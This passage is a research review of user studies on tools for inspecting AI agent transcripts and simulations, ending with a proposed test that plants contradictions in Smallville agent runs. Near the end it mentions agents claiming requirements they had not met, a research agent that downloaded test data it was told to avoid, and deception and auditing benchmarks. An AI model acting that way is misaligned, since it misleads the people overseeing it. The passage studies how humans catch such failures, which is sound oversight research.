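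Three people began by looking for faults they already knew about. One searched for "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", which often signal a refusal. Another wanted to catch too much bold text and needless openings such as "here is". Participants kept collections of such faults and checked each new model for them.

Others started from the charts and clusters. One noticed a category of prompts with an unusually high win rate, filtered for it and saw a cluster about conciseness. They then had the tool count the words in each answer and found that some answers were too short. The person who had searched for "I'm sorry" later selected a cluster called "Avoids harmful content", and the tool listed "I'm sorry" along with other phrases they had been looking up one at a time.

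People switched between these approaches within a single session. The study can't show which one works best, because Kahng and colleagues didn't check whether the six participants reached correct conclusions.

### Sixteen students and a hidden plot

An older experiment used a task that had a correct answer. Kang, Görg and Stasko, in *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, gave 16 graduate students 90 minutes to find a terrorist plot in 50 short, fictional intelligence reports. The plot was an attack on American airports with stolen missiles, and 23 of the reports contained clues to it. Two graders marked each student's written summary and lists of people, places and events, taking off points for wrong entries in the lists.

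Four students worked on paper, four had text files and a keyword search, and four had a search tool that also highlighted names and places. The last four used Jigsaw, a visual analytics system with linked views of the documents and of the people, places and organisations in them. The Jigsaw group averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 50, 50 and 44 for the others. This is weak evidence for the tool because each group had only four people, scores in the paper group alone ranged from 23 to 87, and the Jigsaw group had extra training.

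Kang and colleagues also identified four strategies from video and activity logs. Grouping the individual scores by strategy gives these averages:

| Strategy | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skim everything, then return to what looks relevant | 6 | 63 |
| Read every document closely from the start | 3 | 35 |
| Search for guessed keywords, such as "terrorist" | 3 | 34 |
| Read a few documents, find a clue and follow it | 4 | 77 |

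The four students who followed a clue had a high average partly because two of them used Jigsaw. The other two averaged 62, about the same as the skimmers. The close readers had trouble seeing the whole story, and one said afterwards that he should have scanned everything several times first.

Selective reading produced both the lowest and the highest scores in the study. Two students each read 31 of the 50 documents. One started by searching for al-Qaeda, traced three of its members and was still searching for irrelevant terms an hour later. He scored 15. The other also began with the wrong story, and his first six searches found nothing useful. But he noticed that other names kept coming up, dropped his first idea and scored 95.

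### From a shoebox to a story

Kang and colleagues compared what they saw with a well-known model of sensemaking, the process of turning raw material into an explanation. Pirolli and Card based this model on studies of intelligence analysts. It has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst collects possibly useful material in a "shoebox" and copies the best pieces into an "evidence file". In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges this evidence in a schema, such as a timeline or a map, uses it to support a hypothesis, and then writes a report. The analyst may go back for more material at any point.

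In Smallville, the shoebox might contain Tom's 12 remarks about the election and the conversations around them. The evidence file would contain the few remarks in which he gives an opinion of Sam. The analyst might put these on a timeline with each listener's name and find that Tom praises Sam only to Sam's supporters. To test that hypothesis, the analyst would go back to the shoebox and find out who else Tom talked to.

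The students went through the stages in different orders, and some started from a hypothesis. Organising the evidence into a schema seemed to matter most. All the students who did well had put a lot of effort into it, while those who merely copied facts into their notes did poorly. Several said that filling in the lists for the graders had unexpectedly helped them think. Jigsaw gave little help with organising evidence, and most tools for agent transcripts also seem better at finding material than at arranging it. InconLens is a partial exception, because its users edit a shared list of milestones.

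The strategies in the two studies overlap. The engineer who noticed the bare code and filtered for similar cases followed a clue. Engineers who began with the charts got an overview, and those who searched for "I'm sorry" used keywords. Keywords seem to have worked better for the engineers than for the students, probably because the engineers knew from experience which words to look for. Someone new to a simulation is more like the students, and should probably read or skim some transcripts before searching. Neither study supports a single order of work for everyone.

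### Forty filters

The freedom to try one view after another also has a cost. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a change to the town's news feed affected what people say about Sam. The overall figures show no difference, so the analyst tries 40 filters, such as remarks by women, remarks made in the café and remarks after 6 pm. If the feed had no effect, and each filter had a 5 per cent chance of producing an impressive difference by luck, the chance of at least one would be

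1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

On average, two of the 40 filters would produce a false pattern. The 87 per cent figure assumes that the filters are independent, and will usually be lower if they share many of the same remarks. But an analyst who judges by eye may be impressed by differences that arise by chance far more than 5 per cent of the time.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often this happens. They gave 28 students invented data about shoppers or sleepers and asked them to explore it with an interactive charting tool for up to 15 minutes, writing down any reliable observations. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they knew which observations were true.

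Over 60 per cent of the observations were false. Among those that claimed a difference or a relationship, an average of 74 per cent were false. One student wrongly concluded that people who fell asleep faster slept better, and spent the rest of her session looking for what made people fall asleep faster.

These percentages shouldn't be carried over to other settings. The researchers built real relationships into only about one in ten possible pairs of variables, so there was much more noise than signal to find. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) add that the charts didn't show uncertainty and that the students had no reason to be cautious. They point to another study, in which people using a commercial charting tool to answer specific questions got at most a quarter of them wrong.

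In their own experiment, 180 paid participants looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and decided which sales regions were profitable. Each chart had data from only 20 of a region's 200 stores. Participants won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly marking one. One group saw a dot for each store. The other two groups saw the average, one with a range showing its uncertainty and the other with a curve.

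The groups that saw the uncertainty made fewer false claims than would result from applying a standard statistical test to each chart separately, and the group that saw only dots made more. Displaying uncertainty is only a partial remedy, though, because in all three groups more than a quarter of the regions that people marked as profitable were not. People also didn't become noticeably stricter when they had 20 charts to judge instead of 12. A tool for agent transcripts could apply the finding by drawing an interval, calculated from the number of runs, around each bar.

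### Fresh runs and a log of the search

A more reliable remedy is to test the finding on data the analyst has not explored. Zgraggen and colleagues translated each student's observations into statistical tests and ran them in three ways. When they reused the data the student had explored, and corrected only for the observations the student had written down, 11 per cent of the confirmed discoveries were still false. When they used newly generated data, about 5 per cent were false.

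The third way was to reuse the old data but correct for everything the students had looked at. The students had written down 155 observations. By going through recordings with each of them, the researchers found another 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported. Once the correction included these, the rate of false discoveries was nearly as low as with new data.

Simulations make the first remedy unusually easy, because the analyst can generate new data by running the program again. Before rerunning it, the analyst should write down the exact filter and the direction of the difference. If the feed has no effect, each filter has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false pattern in the first set of runs and a 5 per cent chance of passing the same test in the second. With 40 independent filters, the chance that at least one passes both times is 1 − 0.9975^40, or about 10 per cent.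 Ten fresh runs of modest size would cost about $50, at about $5 each.

When fresh runs are too expensive, the analyst needs a log of every comparison, including the dull ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zgraggen and colleagues used, then limits the expected share of false discoveries. It starts from p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

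limit = 0.05 × k / number of comparisons

The analyst finds the last position at which the p-value is within its limit, and keeps that finding and all those above it. Suppose that 5 of the 40 filters gave p-values under 0.05:

| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.00625 |

Only the first two pass. If the analyst had forgotten to enter the other 35 filters, the limits would have been 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and all five would have passed.

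A tool can record filters automatically, but the filters don't show which comparisons an analyst made. Someone who opens a chart may compare several pairs of bars or none. The researchers needed video, eye tracking and long interviews to reconstruct the students' comparisons. They have shown that a complete log works when experts compile it afterwards, but not that an analyst's own log would work as well.

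*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) proposes building the correction into the tool. A prototype from the same research group guesses which comparison the user is making and tests it immediately. A gauge beside the charts shows how much of an error budget is left. The guesses can be wrong, because a chart doesn't reveal whether the user is comparing averages, shapes or something else.

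### Trusting the display

People can also misread a single chart if they accept it without checking. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of one's own judgement. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied it in *Interpreting Interpretability* among data scientists, who might be expected to resist it.

The researchers observed 11 people using one of two popular tools that chart how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. The researchers had built in six common problems. For instance, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as careless programmers sometimes do with missing values. This caused a strange spike at 38 in the chart.

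Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

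Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with scrambled labels that made the least important facts appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which suggests that the content of the charts affected them. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the others did, and were no less willing to put the model into use. Of everyone surveyed, only 18 per cent rated the model as unready. More experienced people were less likely to accept the scrambled charts.

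Analysts can easily make the same mistake with agent transcripts. If a tool labels Tom an opponent of Sam, an analyst may read Tom's remark "Sam works hard for the town" as sarcasm. Knowing a scanner's error rate helps somewhat, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels. The analyst's confidence isn't a good guide either. The developers in Sheng and colleagues' experiment felt more confident with summaries than with logs alone, but the experiment had no answer key for checking whether that confidence was justified.

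An analyst could hide the tool's labels, label 20 remarks, and only then compare the two sets, so that the tool's labels don't influence the analyst's first reading. Each disagreement would give the analyst a specific remark to look at again. Kahng and colleagues report that one engineer did something similar by hiding the score column, but they didn't test whether this made anyone's judgements more accurate.

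A team could also copy Kaur and colleagues' method and give an analyst a display with a few deliberately wrong labels. The number the analyst catches would measure how carefully that person checks. The study didn't address whether practice with such displays makes people more careful.

### Wrong leads and unreliable sources

Kang and colleagues saw students develop tunnel vision about what mattered. A tool can make this worse if it shows only documents that match the current search. The student who began with al-Qaeda ran about 60 searches, and few of them retrieved the most important reports.

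Reading remarks at random is a simple remedy, because the analyst's theory no longer affects which ones are read. If 5 per cent of the remarks in a run concern something the analyst hasn't thought of, such as a rumour about the pharmacy, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Rarer surprises would take far more reading to find, as would a scanner's misses. Some of the Google engineers chose examples this way, but neither Kahng and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested whether it prevents mistakes.

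Some professional intelligence analysts use a more deliberate method, which Kang and colleagues describe from an earlier study. The analysts list all the possible explanations and mark whether each piece of evidence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. For example, Tom criticised Sam to Isabella and later praised him to John, which fits both a change of mind and a habit of pleasing the listener. If Tom criticises Sam to Isabella again, a change of mind looks less likely. An analyst who had considered only a change of mind might have stopped at the praise. Kang and colleagues didn't compare this method with others.

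Unlike the students, who assumed that every report was accurate, professionals also consider who supplied a piece of information, how that person got it and whether anyone else confirms it. An analyst of simulated agents has to do the same, because agents make claims about one another that may be false. If John tells the reporter that Tom has agreed to vote for Sam, the analyst has to read the conversation between John and Tom to find out what Tom agreed to.

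## Testing whether an inspection tool helps

Careful habits don't help much if the tool is worse than a text search. To test a tool, researchers have people do similar tasks with it and with a baseline interface, the simpler tool they would otherwise use. The AgentLens and DiLLS papers each report such a comparison, as does the paper on the interface that shows many outputs on one page.

Many visual tools get a weaker test or none. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of tools that combine language models with charts, found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. In almost all of these evaluations, people used the system, gave an interview and filled in a questionnaire. Cao and colleagues evaluated SocialFiVis in much the same way with 13 people, nine newly recruited. Such a study can show that a display is confusing,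 but not whether people would have done just as well without it.

### AgentLens against a replay

Lu and colleagues recruited 14 people from a university, mostly students in fields such as computer science and sociology. Some were experienced developers of agent systems, but none had helped design AgentLens. The baseline used the same Smallville records as AgentLens. It replayed the town on a map, described what each agent was doing, and could list an agent's personality, memories and past events as plain text.

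Each person had 40 minutes for tasks on both systems, in random order. The tasks came in two versions of similar difficulty, so that nobody could reuse an answer. Six were short questions:

| Subject of the question | Average time with AgentLens | Average time with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's characteristics | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| One agent's behaviour | 44.5 | 88.8 |
| Interactions (first question) | 20.0 | 92.2 |
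| Interactions (second question) | 38.2 | 81.6 |
| Causes (first question) | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Causes (second question) | 51.3 | 180.7 |

The times must be in seconds, since 180 minutes wouldn't fit in a 40-minute session. People were also more accurate with AgentLens. On the last question, 6 of 14 people failed with the baseline, so the baseline's average time for that question is hard to interpret.

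In three longer tasks, which were closer to what an analyst of a simulation does, participants had to trace how a topic spread, explain why several agents had gathered in one place, and find some unexpected behaviour. Nearly everyone considered tracing the topic impossible with the baseline. With AgentLens, 9 of the 14 participants traced the topic and 9 explained a gathering. The tool clearly made these tasks possible for some people, but the share who would succeed is very uncertain, since the 95 per cent Wilson interval for 9 out of 14 is 39 to 84 per cent.

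Most participants began the topic task with AgentLens's memory search. The baseline had no equivalent, as Lu and colleagues describe it. Adding a search box that found every mention of "party" might have removed much of the difference between the two tools, and it would have taken far less work to build than three linked views. Lu and colleagues chose the baseline because it copied the displays that existing simulations offered. The comparison is a fair test of whether AgentLens improved on those displays, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the visual design.

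Participants rated the tool's features favourably, giving eight statements about them average scores of 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5. The lowest score was for whether the cause tracing was expected and credible. AgentLens scored 67.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. This is about average for software. Lu and colleagues call the result exhilarating, but also a reminder that the tool needs work. Several participants said it required some technical knowledge.

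### DiLLS against a log

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 developers, with an average age of 24. All had built multi-agent systems for research, and three had also worked on them in industry. The researchers ran Magentic-One on 50 benchmark questions and chose four it got wrong. One was how many more dog questions than owner questions appeared in a table from a 2001 article.

Each developer diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and a different one with a baseline that showed the log in chronological order instead of the layered summaries. The researchers balanced the assignments so that every run appeared equally often with each interface. Developers had 20 minutes per run. Before using DiLLS, they had a short tutorial and 15 minutes to get used to it.

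They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence in their findings averaged 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

However, the first result counts what people reported, and some of those reports may have been wrong. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answer key, because diagnosis depends on a person's experience and opinions. To compensate, they asked participants to give evidence for each failure and explain how they would fix it. This probably discouraged guessing, but a participant could still quote a real line of the log to support a mistaken diagnosis.

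They also measured agreement. Three people examined each case with each interface, and the researchers compared the types of failure they identified:

| Who identified the failure | With DiLLS | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| All three participants | 58 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Two of the three | 25 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Only one | 17 per cent | 50 per cent |

These percentages are consistent with totals as small as 12 failures with DiLLS and 10 with the log, so a few different reports could have changed them a lot. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because everyone who used DiLLS on a case saw the same labels marking which actions had failed. These labels helped nine of the 12 participants choose where to look. If a label was wrong, three people could easily have agreed on the same mistake.

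DiLLS's advantage was clearest for impractical plans and skipped actions, which its upper layers make easy to see. One participant hadn't realised that agents could skip a task, so the tool may have helped partly by teaching people which failures to look for. Researchers could test this by giving the baseline group a one-page list of failure types. If the difference mostly disappeared, the list would be a much simpler way to get most of the benefit.

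### Nine emails and fifty answers

Gero and colleagues tested their interface with 24 graduate students. Each student did two kinds of task with both the interface and a plain list, which showed outputs in collapsible groups by model or prompt.

In the first task, students read nine rewrites of an email, such as a request for a letter of recommendation, then chose one and edited it. The interface did not significantly affect how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Everyone rated their final email above 5 out of 7, so there was little room for improvement. Gero and colleagues suggest the task was too easy, because people can read nine short emails in a few minutes.

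The second task involved 50 pieces of advice on one subject, such as how to prepare for an exam. GPT-3.5 had written half and GPT-4 the other half. Students had up to 10 minutes to list differences between the models, and they listed significantly more with the new interface. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes on average compared with 8.8.

Students who spent more time on the task tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues think the new interface may have kept people engaged. This is plausible, since some people in the pilot studies found the task exhausting and wanted to give up after about 8 minutes. But someone who notices more differences also needs more time to write them down. Comparing how many differences each person had listed after 8 minutes would show whether the interface helped people find them faster or only kept them searching for longer.

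The two tasks differed in the kind of work as well as the number of outputs, so they don't show that the interface becomes useful somewhere between nine outputs and 50, a limitation Gero and colleagues mention. They also note that their studies involved few tasks about finding outliers, and finding a rare remark is a task of that kind.

An author tidied the lists before the count without knowing which student or interface each came from. This protects against favouritism, but false differences still counted towards the total. A student might write that GPT-4 recommends more sleep after seeing it in three answers, even if GPT-3.5 recommends it just as often. With 50 short answers on file, someone could have checked most such claims by counting the answers that supported them.

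The researchers also ran the sessions themselves, on their own laptops. Students who guessed which interface was new may have given it higher ratings or worked harder with it.

### Who took part, and what they looked for

The three studies had 50 participants in total, most of them students or people in their early twenties. A researcher who has worked with one simulation for a month might gain less from a new tool because they already know the agents' names and what to search for, or more because they have had time to learn a complicated display. Sheng and colleagues say they want to study these long-term effects.

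None of the three studies tested whether people can detect a gap between what an agent believes and what it says. AgentLens's users came closest when they traced a topic, but they only had to find out who had told whom. Someone could do that perfectly without noticing that Tom praised Sam Moore to one neighbour but said he opposed Moore when answering a belief probe.

### More confidence and the same mistakes

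People's preferences are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the AGDebugger study, most participants preferred the full tool, but they described errors equally well with a reduced version. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern among 12 employees of a large technology company, who judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and none of the participants had taken part in the team's earlier studies.

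The baseline showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The new interface added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Each person judged four answers with each interface. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the baseline (72.9 per cent) and 37 of 48 with the new interface (77.1 per cent).

The average results imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the baseline. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the baseline and 4.82 with the new interface. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

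People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the baseline. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that participants could use the web and often did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

The researchers suspect that green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had only claimed to meet it. DiLLS has a similar weakness, because it relies on the agent system to judge its own progress.

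In an earlier study, the same team compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements, although the questions differed between the designs. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. A neat diagram of how Tom came to support Sam could mislead an analyst in the same way if every step looks sensible but one never happened.

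### Errors that researchers planted

An answer key is easier to make if the researchers insert the errors themselves. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiscoveryAgent* with a paper that an AI research agent had produced. They changed the paper to misrepresent results in the agent's code or logs, then gave eight reviewers an hour to find the errors. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an audit agent, a language-model assistant that could search those records and answer questions about them.

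| Result | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The audit agent looks moderately useful if we count only the findings, but the difference between the groups is far larger when we use the answer key. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with four people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The second group also had more records, which may explain some of the benefit.

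Some of the 19 unmatched findings in the second group may be real errors in the paper that nobody planted, rather than false alarms. In the same project, an audit agent found that the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid.

The evaluation of *ProactiveVA* (2025), a visual analytics tool with an assistant that offers help unprompted, also scored correctness but was less controlled. Ten people searched for events in a dataset, and the researchers scored how many events they reported, in how much detail and how often they were right. The researchers compared the results with an earlier study without the assistant, so differences between the two groups of people could have affected the result.

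Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, come closer to the question of whether words match intentions. They recruited people online to answer questions about transcripts in three deception datasets with known answers, and compared the majority answer with that of a language model, GPT-5-mini:

| Dataset | Items | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
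| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3 per cent | 81.7 per cent |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3 per cent | 81.7 per cent |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2 per cent | 57.8 per cent |

The difference on Hidden Agenda is a single item. Xu and colleagues then tried breaking each question into smaller ones on the items where the model was least confident. This helped with some other kinds of task but didn't improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets. They suspect the smaller questions were about the content of the conversation rather than whether anyone was being deceptive. They used only about 30 deception items, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a tool for sorting Tom's remarks by topic will help anyone notice that he is insincere.

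### Planting contradictions in Smallville

These studies suggest a better test for tools that inspect simulated agents. Researchers could plant ten contradictions in a Smallville run by privately instructing agents, at chosen moments, to tell one listener the opposite of their recorded stance. For example, if belief probes show that Tom opposes Sam, the program could tell Tom to praise Sam to John. John's unscripted reply would then fit what Tom said. If the researchers instead rewrote Tom's remark afterwards, John's reply would no longer fit, and participants could find the planted remarks by looking for odd replies.

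The researchers would then remove the instructions from every record participants can open. They would also probe a copy of Tom before and after the remark, using two wordings, to check that he hadn't changed his mind.

The run should include some decoys too. For example, an agent might really change its stance between two conversations, or an opponent of Sam might say that he works hard, which doesn't contradict opposing him. A second run with no planted contradictions would show how often people still report them, provided that participants know some runs may have none planted.

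Some planted remarks may be easy to spot without the belief probes. Queen and colleagues checked for a similar problem in a separate, automated test. A model looking for altered claims had an F1 score of 0.965 with the research records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. In Smallville, a few people could read the conversations without the probes. If they still found most of the contradictions, the remarks would be too obvious.

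Other contradictions will occur without instruction. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools, has the same problem, because its models also had quirks that nobody planted. Two judges who don't know which interface produced each report should therefore examine every reported contradiction that isn't in the answer key.

Participants would use three interfaces, all with the same transcripts and belief probes:

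- the records with keyword search;
- the records with keyword search and a report by a language model that has read the whole run, with links to its evidence;
- the records with keyword search and the visual tool.

A test of an inspection tool should compare it with a search box and with a written report on the run. The second comparison matters because coding agents can now write such a report for any run, and a tool that is no better than the report may not be worth building. Participants should get the same amount of training on all three interfaces.

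Each participant would use every interface, each with a different run, and the researchers would balance the order of the interfaces and which runs they are paired with. Participants should be new to the tool and the runs, and at least some should analyse simulations for a living. Someone other than the tool's builders should run the sessions. Participants should be free to stop when they are satisfied. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly oversee agents by spot-checking, so a test that forces everyone to read for an hour may exaggerate how much they would find at work.

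The number of participants depends on how much their scores vary. In the DiLLS study, the standard deviations were 1.84 failures with the tool and 1.23 with the log. If people's scores with two interfaces are unrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.2. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one contradiction, at the usual 5 per cent standard, the researchers would need

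number of people ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.2² / 1² ≈ 38

With 12 people, they would have the same chance only if the difference were about 1.8 contradictions.

### Scoring the reports

To score a point, a participant would have to identify both the remark and the probe answer it contradicts. Naming Tom wouldn't be enough, because someone could be right about him for the wrong reason. Participants would also state how likely each report was to be correct.

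Suppose a typical participant produces these results on runs with ten planted contradictions:

| | Search only | Model's report | Visual tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions reported | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Planted ones found | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| False alarms | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Recall | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Precision | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
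| Average stated confidence | 60 per cent | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |

F1 is twice the number found, divided by the number reported plus the number planted. For the visual tool this is 14/24, or 0.58.

The visual tool led to 14 reports and search led to 6, but the number of reports alone is a misleading measure of how well a tool works. The visual tool also had the highest recall, though the model's report had the highest F1. People using the visual tool were 85 per cent confident but right only half the time, while people using search slightly underestimated their accuracy.

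F1 isn't always the right basis for choosing a tool, because it doesn't reflect how harmful a false alarm is to the user. If each contradiction found adds 1 point and each false alarm subtracts c points, the visual tool scores 7 − 7c and the model's report scores 6 − 3c. The visual tool is better only if c is below 0.25. It might be that low for an analyst who can check each reported contradiction with one click. Someone who plans to publish the list without checking it should prefer the model's report.

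The judges' decisions could change this result. Suppose they find that three of the visual tool's seven false alarms are real contradictions that nobody planted, and all the other false alarms are confirmed as false. The visual tool's precision then rises from 50 to 71 per cent, because 10 of its 14 reports are correct. Even if the three extra contradictions earn no points, the tool's score becomes 7 − 4c, which beats the model's report whenever a false alarm loses fewer points than a found contradiction earns.
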